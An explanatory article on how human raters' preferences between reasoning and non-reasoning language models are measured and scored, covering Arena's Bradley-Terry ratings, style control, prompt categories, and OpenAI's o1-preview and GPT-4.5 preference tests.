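# Human preference comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models by task category

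## How preferences between models are measured

Chatbot developers and people choosing between chatbots often compare language models by asking readers which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. The readers usually don't know which model wrote which answer. These tests suit requests with no single correct answer, such as writing a wedding speech, though developers also use them for code and mathematics. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem at length before it replies, and reported that raters preferred it to the older GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks such as personal writing. Later tests used different models, voters and statistics, so interpreting their results requires knowing how the models differ and how votes are converted into scores.

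### Reasoning models and their training

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Post-training is all the later training that turns this predictor into a usable assistant. A reasoning model is a language model whose post-training has taught it, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many answers, the good ones earn a reward, and training makes similar behaviour more likely. A non-reasoning model answers directly. Raschka warns in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that "reasoning" refers to the step-by-step text before the answer and does not imply a likeness to human thought. Chat products often hide that text, so a person comparing answers may notice only a delay.

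A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute on its own. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training its R1 model with such rewards. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A symbolic algebra package checks the mathematics, and a compiler or a set of unit tests checks the code. DeepSeek added a reward for placing the reasoning between two markers, so that software can separate it from the answer. No reward depended on the quality of the reasoning. Raschka reports that DeepSeek tried rewarding it and found no benefit. Rewarding outcomes was enough for the model to learn to spell out steps, backtrack and correct its mistakes.

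To train a chatbot on human ratings, developers ask raters to choose between two answers to a prompt, fit a second model (a reward model) to predict such choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, a 2024 paper, points out that each answer is typically compared only once, with one other answer, so the data are sparse. But the method works for any request that a person can judge, including a letter of condolence, for which nobody can write a unit test. Raters can, however, miss an error in a long proof that a checker would catch.

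Training that rewards correct answers can improve a model a great deal on checkable tasks and not at all on others, because the reward does not measure qualities such as whether a toast is funny. Some of what the model learns, such as keeping several constraints in view, may carry over to writing, but so may habits that readers dislike, and the reward does not measure either effect. Results also varied by task before reasoning models existed, so a difference between tasks does not by itself prove that reasoning caused it. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) compared Meta's Llama 3 70B with five top-ranked models of that spring. Llama 3 won on open-ended writing and creative problems, lost on mathematics and coding, and did worse as prompts got harder.

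### Three different comparisons

People who ask whether readers prefer reasoning models may have any of three experiments in mind.

Most rankings compare separately built models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Buyers can use the results to see which product people prefer for a given type of request. The results cannot show whether reasoning caused the preference, because the products may also differ in size, training text, the ratings used in post-training, and house style.

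Comparing two models trained differently from the same base comes closer to explaining a preference. DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, so comparing them shows the combined effect of all the differences in their post-training. R1 had several stages of training, and Raschka notes that it writes at length even for simple prompts and has no built-in way to stop thinking. On the creative-writing ranking of 22 November 2026 from Arena (2026), the public voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, R1 ranked 160th and V3 190th. The updated releases of the two models ranked in the opposite order, with V3 135th and R1 139th, and neither comparison isolates the effect of thinking.

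Comparing one model with thinking on and off is the best available way to test whether thinking before an answer makes people like the answer more. Alibaba's Qwen3 has a switch for this. When thinking is off, the software inserts an empty thinking block at the start of the reply, and the model goes straight to its answer. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) similarly describes its pairs of Claude variants as one language model with different amounts of computing at answer time.

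Comparing the same model with thinking on and off does not measure the effect of reasoning *training*, because both variants have had that training. It may have made the model better or worse at writing letters in both modes, so a tie on letters could occur whether the training helped or hurt. Qwen's developers trained the model on examples of both modes, so its "off" variant is not an untouched older model. Many recent models also offer several levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks, so "on" can mean very different amounts of thinking. Since most of today's language models have had some training on verifiable rewards, as Raschka observes, a true non-reasoning model is getting harder to find for comparison.

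### From votes to scores

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the site of the same name, then a project of the research group LMSYS, collects votes. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The visitor votes for one, selects "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The site reveals the names after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast while the names are visible do not count towards the rankings. LMSYS also filtered out conversations that name a model or company. It asked visitors to choose between answers instead of scoring each out of ten because it saw no easy way to get so many strangers to apply the same grading standard.

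The simplest summary of such votes is a win rate, which depends on how ties are counted. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 50 choose A, 26 choose B and 24 call it a tie. A's win rate is 50% if only wins count, 65.8% if ties are excluded, and 62% if each tie counts as half a win. Arena adopted the half-win rule for its scores in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post on its change of rating system. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) compares that rule with several alternatives, including models that predict ties as a separate outcome.

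A win rate describes one pair. To rank hundreds of models, many of which have rarely or never met, Arena and Scale AI both use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each model a single score, s, and ties the chance of a win to the difference between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sA − sB)/400))

Two models with equal scores each have a one-half chance of winning a vote. Claude Opus 4.7 appears twice on Arena's creative-writing board, at 1,489 points with the effort label "High" and at 1,482 with no label. For this 7-point difference, the formula gives the higher-scoring version a 1/(1 + 10^(−7/400)) ≈ 0.510 chance of winning, or about 51 votes in every 100.

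The formula also runs backwards, from a win rate p to a lead in points:

sA − sB = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

If raters choose one model 63.2% of the time, p/(1 − p) is 0.632/0.368, or 1.717. The base-10 logarithm of that is 0.235, and multiplying by 400 gives a lead of about 94 points. A lead of 200 points corresponds to a win rate of 76%, and one of 400 points to 91%. In the example with ties, the same votes would give A a lead over B of 85 points if ties count as half-wins and 114 if they are left out.

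The 400 and the 10 are conventions that Arena adopted from chess ratings. Chiang and colleagues write the model with the natural exponential instead. This gives the same predictions, but one unit on their scale equals about 174 points on the chess-style scale.

A computer searches for the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable. Because the fit uses every vote, it can predict the result between two models that have never been compared directly. It assumes that each model has one fixed strength, whoever the opponent is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of Arena, adds two more assumptions, that the match-ups come from unbiased sampling and that a chain of match-ups connects every model to every other. Voters' preferences could violate the fixed-strength assumption. If they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the fit would score the three models as nearly tied. Where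 two models have been compared often enough, their direct win rate is better evidence about that pair than the gap between their scores.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion such as a win rate. At the usual 95% level, the interval excludes an even split only when the win rate differs from 50% by more than 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of votes. A win rate of 63.2% meets this threshold after 56 votes, while a win rate of 51% needs about 9,600.

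### Style control

Voters respond to presentation as well as content, and to length above all. A model that writes long, heavily formatted answers can collect votes for that reason alone. Style control adds a term to the formula to absorb the effect:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(sA − sB + g1·z1 + … + gk·zk)/400))

Each z measures the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each g is the number of points that one unit of this difference is worth. The fit estimates the g values and the scores together from the votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method with four features: length in tokens (the word pieces that models read and write), and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the method divides the difference between the two answers' values by their sum, then puts the result on a common scale. A 20-token difference therefore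 counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02) than between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33).

The adjusted gap sA − sB estimates how the two models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. The estimate can be wrong because length and quality often rise together. In LMSYS's own example, adding a step-by-step explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. This problem is acute in comparisons of reasoning models, because style control may remove credit for a model's good explanations, while the raw score may reward padding.

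Other terms can be added in the same way. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's Showdown ranking, based on votes users cast in the middle of their own conversations, adjusts for waiting time. This adjustment is directly relevant to thinking variants, since thinking takes time. Arena added two corrections in May, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats on its site, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage to models from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns. The meaning of a "style-controlled" score therefore varies slightly by site and date.

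### Sorting prompts into categories

Claims about mathematics or writing depend on which prompts each category includes. Arena had more than two million prompts to label, too many to sort by hand. According to Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, staff write a checklist, and a language model decides whether each prompt meets it. For creative writing, the list includes originality, emotional or artistic expression, and writing that goes beyond factual reporting. Arena uses a simpler method for code, a program that looks for code blocks, names of programming languages and similar markers. Much everyday correspondence falls outside creative writing. A request for a thank-you email does not count, for example, but a request for a humorously sarcastic one does. Finding the derivative of a given function counts as mathematics, but "Explain what a derivative is" does not.

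The sorting model also makes mistakes. Arena checked its first creative-writing classifier against labels from GPT-4o-mini. The classifier found 96.6% of the prompts that GPT-4o-mini considered creative, but only 66.7% of the prompts it put in the category belonged there by that standard. When a third of a category's prompts don't belong in it, its ranking will look more like the overall ranking than it should. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a replacement that raised the share of correctly included prompts to 87.6%, though it missed more of the creative ones. The reference labels this time were those that at least two of four large models agreed on, so human judgment entered only indirectly. The new classifier also sharply reduced the share of prompts labelled "instruction following", with no comparable change in what people were asking.

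LMArena can put a prompt in several categories, so the shares of the seven categories in its data add up to 134%. Creativity is also one of its criteria for a "hard prompt". Scale AI assigns each prompt to only one of fourteen task types and grades its difficulty by the education a person would need to answer it. It classes a request for a story about a dog as "generation", which it defines without mentioning originality. The two sites' results for "writing" therefore cover different sets of requests.

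To rank models within a category, LMArena applies its usual method to only the conversations in that category, which leaves fewer votes for each model. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes. On 22 November 2026, the overall board of Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes and the creative-writing board had 1,508,322, about a sixth as many. If votes are spread over the models in the same way on both boards, the creative-writing intervals are about two and a half times as wide. Intervals on small boards are very wide. On one board in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), which had 52,096 votes in all, the leading model scored 1,503 from 179 votes, with an interval of ±47 points, and a lower-ranked model with 1,111 votes had an interval of ±21 points.

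### Ranks and scores

A model's rank shows how many models scored higher, but not by how much. The top fifteen models on Arena's creative-writing board are within 43 points of each other, so the rating formula gives the leader only a 56% chance of being preferred to the fifteenth. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon rank third and fourth with the same rounded score, 1,518.

LMArena prints a rank spread next to each model's rank to show how uncertain it is. The best rank in the spread places the model below only those whose entire confidence interval lies above its own. The worst rank places it below every model whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. A model that ranked first with 179 votes had a spread from 1 to 38. LMArena used to publish only the best rank, which favored new models with few votes.

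Only score differences within one board are meaningful, because the site sets the general level of scores by assigning one model an arbitrary value. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon has 1,527 points overall and 1,518 in creative writing, but the nine-point difference does not show that it is worse at creative writing.

Carbon's rank also drops, from first overall to fourth in creative writing, where Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 have passed or tied it. Yet it leads its sibling Gemini 4 Neon by 15 points overall and 14 in creative writing, so its expected win rate against Neon is practically the same. Neon itself falls from third to fifth, while its lead over Meta's Muse Wonder grows from zero to 16 points. A model can lose places in a category because other models do well there, and still beat the model it is being compared with. It is just as easy to read too much into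 a gap in rank. The two entries for Claude Opus 4.7 rank 11th and 15th but are only 7 points apart, which gives the higher-rated entry an expected 51 votes in 100.

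## OpenAI's test of o1-preview against GPT-4o

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1, on 12 September 2024. The launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), mostly reports exam and benchmark scores, but it also briefly describes a preference test. OpenAI's "human trainers" saw an unlabelled answer from o1-preview and another from GPT-4o to challenging, open-ended prompts in a broad range of domains, and voted for the one they preferred. They preferred o1-preview "by a large margin" in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks. OpenAI said this suggested that the model did not suit every use.

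The launch post is the right source to cite for this result, though writers often credit it to the o1 system card, a safety report that OpenAI (2024) published on the same day. The card contains no preference test by domain. It describes other tests in which people judged answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, and for some of them it reports the kind of numbers that the launch post omits.

### Results in the five domains

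The post gives win rates only in a chart, which has a bar for each of five domains: personal writing, editing text, computer programming, data analysis and mathematical calculation. OpenAI's *Imparare a ragionare con gli LLM* (2024), the Italian version of the post, includes a description of the chart for people who cannot see it. The description mentions error bars for the confidence intervals, a scale from 0 to 100 and a dashed reference line, but no values. OpenAI's wording establishes that o1-preview won in programming, data analysis and mathematics by margins the company considered large, but not how large the margins were or which was largest. Public voters on Arena also rated o1-preview especially highly in mathematics and programming soon after its release, though The Decoder cautioned that it had just under 3,000 votes.

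In the two language domains, personal writing and editing, "not preferred" could mean that o1-preview either tied or lost. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that evaluators preferred GPT-4o's responses to personal writing prompts, so o1-preview lost in that domain, by an unknown margin. The article does not mention editing. OpenAI refers to "tasks" in the plural, and only two of the five domains are language tasks, so o1-preview presumably did not win at editing either, though it may have tied.

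A small loss would also be hard to tell from a tie. If o1-preview had won 47% of the votes on personal writing, for example, OpenAI would have needed about 1,070 votes in that domain for a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split. The published text therefore doesn't support the claim that reasoning models are worse at personal writing.

The system card has the closest published figures on writing. In one test, people read two short political messages as if on social media and chose the more persuasive. A near-final version of o1-preview won 53.8% of these comparisons with GPT-4o, which OpenAI called a modest increase. In another test, people graded arguments meant to change a Reddit user's mind. A randomly chosen argument from the same version had an 81.8% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen human one, compared with 78.1% for GPT-4o. So o1-preview did not lose to GPT-4o at every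 kind of writing. Persuasion may favor a reasoning model, though, because a good argument can make up for a stiff tone more easily there than in a letter to a friend.

### Accuracy gains and preference margins

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-4o solved 9.3%, according to the appendix of OpenAI's launch post. That is a gain of about 35 percentage points. The most quoted numbers in the post show a gain of 62 points on the same exam, from 12% for GPT-4o to 74% for o1, but o1 was unreleased and the trainers did not rate its answers.

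Even a gain of that size produces a smaller lead in votes than one might expect. Take a rater who always picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise chooses at random. Let a be the share of problems that GPT-4o gets right and b the share that o1-preview gets right. O1-preview wins every time it alone is correct, and half the time when both models are right or both are wrong:

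win rate = P(only o1-preview is right) + ½ × P(both right or both wrong) = ½ + (b − a)/2

The second step works because the chance that only o1-preview is right, minus the chance that only GPT-4o is right, equals b − a, however much the two models' mistakes overlap. The ideal rater's preference rate for o1-preview exceeds 50% by half the accuracy gain. On AIME problems, this rater would choose o1-preview about 68% of the time. The table applies the formula to OpenAI's published single-attempt scores. MATH is a set of competition problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects.

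| Benchmark | GPT-4o correct | o1-preview correct | Win rate if only correctness counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 68% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 63% |
| GPQA Diamond, all subjects | 50.6% | 73.3% | 61% |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 89.4% | 65% |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 59.9% | 60% |
| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 65.9% | 52% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 90.8% | 51% |

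The last column is calculated, and nobody collected votes on these questions. Real raters also miss errors. If they notice which answer is right only half the time and guess otherwise, the AIME figure falls from 68% to 59%. If raters notice every error on MATH but choose GPT-4o's answer 60% of the time when both answers are right or both are wrong, o1-preview's win rate drops from 63% to 57%, assuming the models make their mistakes independently. If raters preferred o1-preview's explanations, the figure would rise instead, so the table's values are not strict upper limits.

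In programming, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o depends heavily on the benchmark. On simulated contests from the website Codeforces, where tests decide whether a program works, GPT-4o reached the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1-preview the 62nd. The gap is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real problems in existing software. GPT-4o scored 33.2% and the final o1-preview 41.4%, according to the system card. By the same formula, that gain would yield a win rate of only 54%. Trainers who mostly saw contest-style puzzles would probably have favored o1-preview by more than trainers who saw everyday repairs, but the launch post does not specify which kind of prompt they got.

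Open-ended prompts, unlike exam questions, can also have more than one good answer. Two analyses of the same sales data can both be sound but emphasize different things, and a model's higher benchmark score doesn't show which one people will prefer. When the request is for a personal letter, there may be no error for the more accurate model to avoid.

### Missing details of the design

OpenAI did not publish the prompts, the number of votes or the number of trainers. It also did not say whether the people judging mathematics and code knew those subjects well enough to check the answers. It called the prompts "challenging", which implies some selection for difficulty. A test on routine requests, which GPT-4o already handled well, might have shown smaller differences.

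OpenAI's account of the test omits the instructions to raters, which matter because a different question can reverse the result. For the system card, 44 biology experts compared models' answers to long questions about biological threats with answers written by human experts, judging accuracy and ease of understanding separately. On accuracy, o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, beat the human answers 67.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better on ease of understanding, beating the human answers 61.2% of the time, compared with 50.6% for o1-mini. OpenAI ran these tests on versions without the final safety training. A rater told only to pick the better answer has to decide how much each quality counts, and may decide differently for a calculation than for a letter.

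The launch post also doesn't report the length of the answers or any adjustment for it. Outside testers told OpenAI that o1-preview was more convincing than GPT-4o in certain domains because its answers were more detailed. Some of its lead in data analysis could therefore come from answers that are more detailed but no more correct.

The post also leaves out whether trainers could declare a tie and, if so, how OpenAI counted ties. OpenAI did report ties for a later test, described in the December 2024 edition of its *o1 System Card*. Specialists in probing models for dangerous behavior talked to GPT-4o and a pre-release version of o1 side by side, without knowing which was which. They rated o1 safer in 59.75% of conversations and GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, with 11.76% ties. O1's win rate is therefore about 60%, 66% or 68%, depending on whether ties count as losses, as half-wins or not at all.

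This December test also compared a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one, but it wasn't a repeat of the September test. The testers judged safety, and OpenAI kept only conversations in which they considered at least one answer unsafe. It published only an overall result, not separate figures for writing, code or mathematics. Testers sometimes judged o1 less safe because it gave more detailed answers to requests for dangerous advice.

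A blind vote on finished answers also doesn't account for price or speed, so it is weak evidence of whether o1-preview was worth using. According to *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, developers paid $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview and $15 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI billed the hidden reasoning as output. o1-preview was slower too. Someone who slightly preferred its data analysis might still have chosen GPT-4o.

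### Other differences between the models

Even with those details and exact margins, the test could not isolate the effect of reasoning training, because it compared two separately built products. OpenAI had not disclosed o1-preview's size or architecture, and neither the launch post nor the September card says that the model shares a base with GPT-4o. The card says that the public data used to train o1-preview and o1-mini included "reasoning data and scientific literature" as key components. Such data could improve answers to technical questions before any reinforcement learning.

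The rest of post-training also matters, and the persuasion test on political messages gives a rough idea of how much. It compared GPT-4o with two reasoning models, a near-final version of o1-preview and a version with different post-training that lacked the additional safety training. According to the card's chart, the near-final version won 53.9% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and the other won 48.8%. OpenAI gave no sample size, so part of this five-point difference may be chance, but a result near 50% in personal writing or editing could easily depend on such post-training choices.

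O1-preview was also an unfinished model, and at least one of its weaknesses was temporary. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions that don't give enough information to answer, so the correct reply is that the answer is unknown. GPT-4o got 97% of these right and o1-preview only 63%. By December the finished o1 scored 96%, according to the web version of the later card (OpenAI, 2024). Someone who had tested only o1-preview might have concluded that reasoning training makes models overconfident on such questions. The September result on personal writing could be a similar flaw of an early release, though OpenAI's published results do not settle this.

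OpenAI (2024) closely repeated the test once, comparing o1-mini with GPT-4o by the same method. According to the launch post for o1-mini, also dated 12 September 2024, raters preferred o1-mini in reasoning-heavy domains but not in language-focused ones. Since o1-mini went through the same reinforcement learning process as o1, this result fits the idea that the process helps with technical prompts and does little for language.

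But o1-mini is a poor test of that idea. OpenAI built it to be small and cheap, and had already optimized it for science, technology and mathematics during pretraining. It was much weaker than GPT-4o on knowledge of other subjects, and answered 7% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly, compared with 38% for GPT-4o. It could therefore have lost on language tasks even without reasoning training.

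In the o1-mini chart, OpenAI also identifies the opponent more precisely, as "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. The shared method suggests that the trainers compared o1-preview with that version too. If so, GPT-4o's advantage on personal writing might reflect OpenAI's continued tuning of it for everyday conversation. Comparing two non-reasoning models can show how much changes other than reasoning affect preferences, and OpenAI published such a comparison, between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, in February 2025.

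## GPT-4.5 and gains without reasoning training

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 to developers and to subscribers paying $200 a month. It was the company's largest model to date, and it answers without a thinking stage. According to OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), it knows more than earlier models, writes better and feels more natural to talk to. Two former employees told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had originally intended the model to be GPT-5, but that its overall improvement was never big enough.

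### Pretraining and post-training

OpenAI's launch post describes two ways to improve a language model. The first is to use more data and computing power for unsupervised learning, the pretraining stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI says this improves a model's knowledge and "intuition", and gives GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as examples. The second is reasoning training, which OpenAI used for o1 and o3-mini. The company expects the two to complement each other, because a model that has learned more in pretraining should be a better starting point for reasoning training.

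Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of extra pretraining, because OpenAI also changed the post-training. OpenAI (2025) says in the model's system card that it used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, both similar to what it had used for GPT-4o. It also developed new techniques for training a large model on data derived from smaller ones. OpenAI credits these techniques with making GPT-4.5 easier to steer, better at understanding nuance and more natural in conversation, all of which a person comparing two chatbots would readily notice.

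OpenAI does not specify whether the smaller models supplied example answers, ratings or something else, or whether any of them was a reasoning model. If one was, GPT-4.5 may have gained some benefits of reasoning training indirectly, even though it does not reason before answering.

An example in the launch post shows the kind of difference post-training can make. A user writes that they are going through a tough time after failing a test. GPT-4.5 sympathizes in a few sentences and asks whether they want to talk about it or be distracted. OpenAI contrasts this with a reply that gives a numbered list of six suggestions, including a study plan. The shorter reply requires no more knowledge of the world than the list does.

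Instructions alone can also greatly change a model's manner. Dataconomy's *GPT-4.5 out-humans humans in new test* (2025) reports on a Turing test, in which people try to tell a human from a program by chatting. When instructed to play a persona well versed in pop culture, GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time. Without the persona, it passed 36% of the time and GPT-4o 21%, so the persona mattered more than the choice of model. Passing for human is a different goal from writing the answer that people prefer, but the persona greatly changed how people judged the model without any change in pretraining.

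The amount of extra pretraining is uncertain. *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (Willison, 2025) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had early access, wrote that GPT-4.5 had ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. OpenAI's system card gives a different quantity, a more than tenfold improvement on GPT-4's computational efficiency. Both figures use GPT-4 as the baseline, but the testers compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, whose training compute OpenAI has not published.

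Outside observers disagreed about what post-training had contributed to GPT-4.5. In *On GPT-4.5*, the blogger Zvi quotes one user who suspected that any "magic" in the model came from reinforcement learning and not from scale, and another who complained that OpenAI had not had time to refine it. Giving a smaller model the same post-training could settle the question, but OpenAI published no such test.

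### The testers' preferences

OpenAI's chart shows the percentage of queries on which testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o, for three kinds of query. *Everything You Need to Know About OpenAI’s GPT-4.5* (Madan, 2025) lists the chart's figures as 56.8% for "creative intelligence", 63.2% for professional queries and 57.0% for everyday queries. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcaster whom Zvi quotes, also gave 63% for professional queries.

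Some other pages give different numbers. *GPT 4.5 Released*, a post by Helicone, which sells monitoring software, gives 58.4% for creative, 70.8% for professional and 56.9% for everyday queries.

| Type of query | OpenAI's chart | Equivalent lead in points | Helicone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative intelligence | 56.8% | 48 | 58.4% |
| Professional | 63.2% | 94 | 70.8% |
| Everyday | 57.0% | 49 | 56.9% |

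There is no good evidence that OpenAI revised its chart. Willison described win rates of 56.8% to 63.2% on launch day, and an early copy of the Helicone post, *GPT 4.5 Released* (Ishola, 2025), is dated two days later. OpenAI's launch post and Madan's article, last updated on 7 April, both give the figures Willison saw. A revision would explain Helicone's numbers only if OpenAI had raised the professional figure to 70.8% and then changed it back. A single typing error cannot explain them, because all three differ from OpenAI's. They may come from another version of the chart, but OpenAI's own figures are the better ones to cite.

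OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 for both professional queries and creative work, but its lead in points was about twice as large for professional queries. Its lead for creative work was practically the same as for everyday queries. Helicone's figures, whose origin is unclear, are also highest for professional queries. OpenAI nevertheless advertised GPT-4.5 as an improvement in writing and conversation, and people often summarize it that way.

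OpenAI did not report how many queries the testers judged, so some of the difference between categories could be chance. Distinguishing 63.2% from 57.0% at the usual 95% confidence level would take roughly 480 queries in each category. That is a modest number for a company of OpenAI's size, so the professional advantage may well be real. Distinguishing 57.0% from 56.8% would take almost half a million in each.

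OpenAI published no definition of "professional" queries. Madan takes the term to mean complex, work-related or technical questions, but it could also cover requests to draft a report or a difficult email. Some of the 63.2% may therefore reflect better writing, and some may reflect better knowledge, which GPT-4.5 clearly had. Everyday questions may also leave less room for a new model to win. Zvi suspected that GPT-4o was already giving essentially the right answer to some of the queries, and wanted to see the results with those excluded or with an "about the same" button.

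Zvi didn't think GPT-4.5's win rates over GPT-4o were that high, while Labenz warned against underestimating them. Labenz recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by only 70 to 30, which many people remember as an enormous advance. On Arena's scale, 70 to 30 is a lead of 147 points, so GPT-4.5's lead over GPT-4o in the professional category was a little under two-thirds as large.

### Accuracy compared with reasoning models

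The launch post also has benchmark scores for GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model. In the table below, SimpleQA tests short factual questions, MMMLU tests knowledge in many languages, and SWE-Lancer Diamond consists of paid freelance programming jobs. OpenAI specifies high reasoning effort for o3-mini on every test except SimpleQA.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
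| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| MMMLU | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

On AIME, o3-mini leads GPT-4.5 by about 51 points, so a rater who cared only about correctness would pick o3-mini on about 75% of such problems. On SimpleQA, the same rater would pick GPT-4.5 about 74% of the time. o3-mini probably does worse there partly because it is a small model and can store fewer facts, so the result does not show that reasoning training damages knowledge. The larger o1 scored 47% on SimpleQA.

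The two coding results conflict, and OpenAI does not explain why. Helicone suggests that freelance jobs depend more on understanding what a client wants. Willison reports a third test, Aider's polyglot benchmark, on which o3-mini scored 60.4%, GPT-4.5 45% and GPT-4o 23.1%. So GPT-4.5 was consistently better than GPT-4o at programming, but it beat a reasoning model only on some tasks.

OpenAI also advertised fewer hallucinations, or made-up answers. GPT-4.5's hallucination rate on SimpleQA was 37.1%, compared with 61.8% for GPT-4o. The accuracy and hallucination rates add up to 99.6% for GPT-4.5 and 100% for GPT-4o, so both models answered almost every question. GPT-4.5 therefore hallucinated less because it knew more answers, not because it admitted ignorance more often. O1's rates add up to only 91%, so it declined to answer about 9% of the questions.

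GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o are close to those OpenAI reported for o1-preview the previous September. On AIME, o1-preview gained 35 points and GPT-4.5 gained 27. The gains were 23 and 18 points on GPQA, and 8 and 7 on SWE-bench Verified. The test conditions differed somewhat, as GPT-4o's own scores on GPQA and SWE-bench Verified vary by about three points between the two reports. Still, GPT-4.5 achieved over three-quarters of o1-preview's improvement on each benchmark without a thinking stage. If raters reward accuracy, they should also prefer GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for mathematics and science, so a preference for o1-preview on such questions is not by itself evidence of a benefit that only reasoning training can provide. Reasoning training can nevertheless take even a small model much further on AIME, where o3-mini scored 87.3%.

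### Why the two OpenAI tests cannot be chained

Testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o for creative work, while in an earlier OpenAI test, raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o for personal writing. People may like GPT-4.5's writing better than o1-preview's, but neither test compared the two directly, and comparing each with GPT-4o is an unreliable way to rank them.

GPT-4o kept changing. Geekflare's *Is ChatGPT-4o Now the Best AI Model?* reports that the version of 26 March 2025 scored 30 points higher on Arena than the January version. A 30-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 54%. An update of that size could close more than half of GPT-4.5's 48-point lead on creative queries. OpenAI's launch post does not identify the version of GPT-4o that testers saw.

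The prompts also differed. The o1-preview test had a domain for personal writing, while "creative intelligence" in the February test could include inventing a game or naming a company, and a personal letter might count as an everyday query instead. OpenAI did not describe the raters in enough detail to show that the two groups had similar tastes or instructions. Since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o are both non-reasoning models, the February test shows that people's preferences can shift considerably without reasoning training, but not how they would have shifted with it.

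### Karpathy's poll

A public poll soon after the launch gave the opposite result for creative writing. Karpathy posted five prompts on X, each with one answer from GPT-4.5 and one from an older model, and let people vote for the better one. In his post, reproduced in Kowatek's *Industry observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*, he called the prompts "funny/amusing" and said he would reveal which model was which after eight hours. An Investing.com article, *GPT-4.5* (2025), lists the results.

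| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| A mock argument in which GPT-4.5 "roasts" GPT-4 | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticizing OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient mythology | 35% |
| A nostalgic poem by a retired search engine | 35% |
| The to-do list of a black hole with imposter syndrome | 36% |

GPT-4.5 lost four of the five votes, averaging 41% of the vote. This surprised Karpathy, who found its answers better in tone, cadence and creativity. Zvi agreed with the majority on all but one of the prompts, though he thought most of the answers were bad whichever model wrote them. He also quoted others who blamed the voters. One reader was shocked by the vote on the poem because the difference had seemed obvious to him.

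It is unclear which model beat GPT-4.5. Karpathy's post refers to "4" and the Investing.com article to GPT-4, but Willison names GPT-4o. A commenter on Zvi's post argued that the original GPT-4 would be the fairer opponent for judging taste, because OpenAI had optimized GPT-4o for speed, price and benchmarks. A loss to the original GPT-4 would be particularly hard to reconcile with the view that more pretraining produces better writing.

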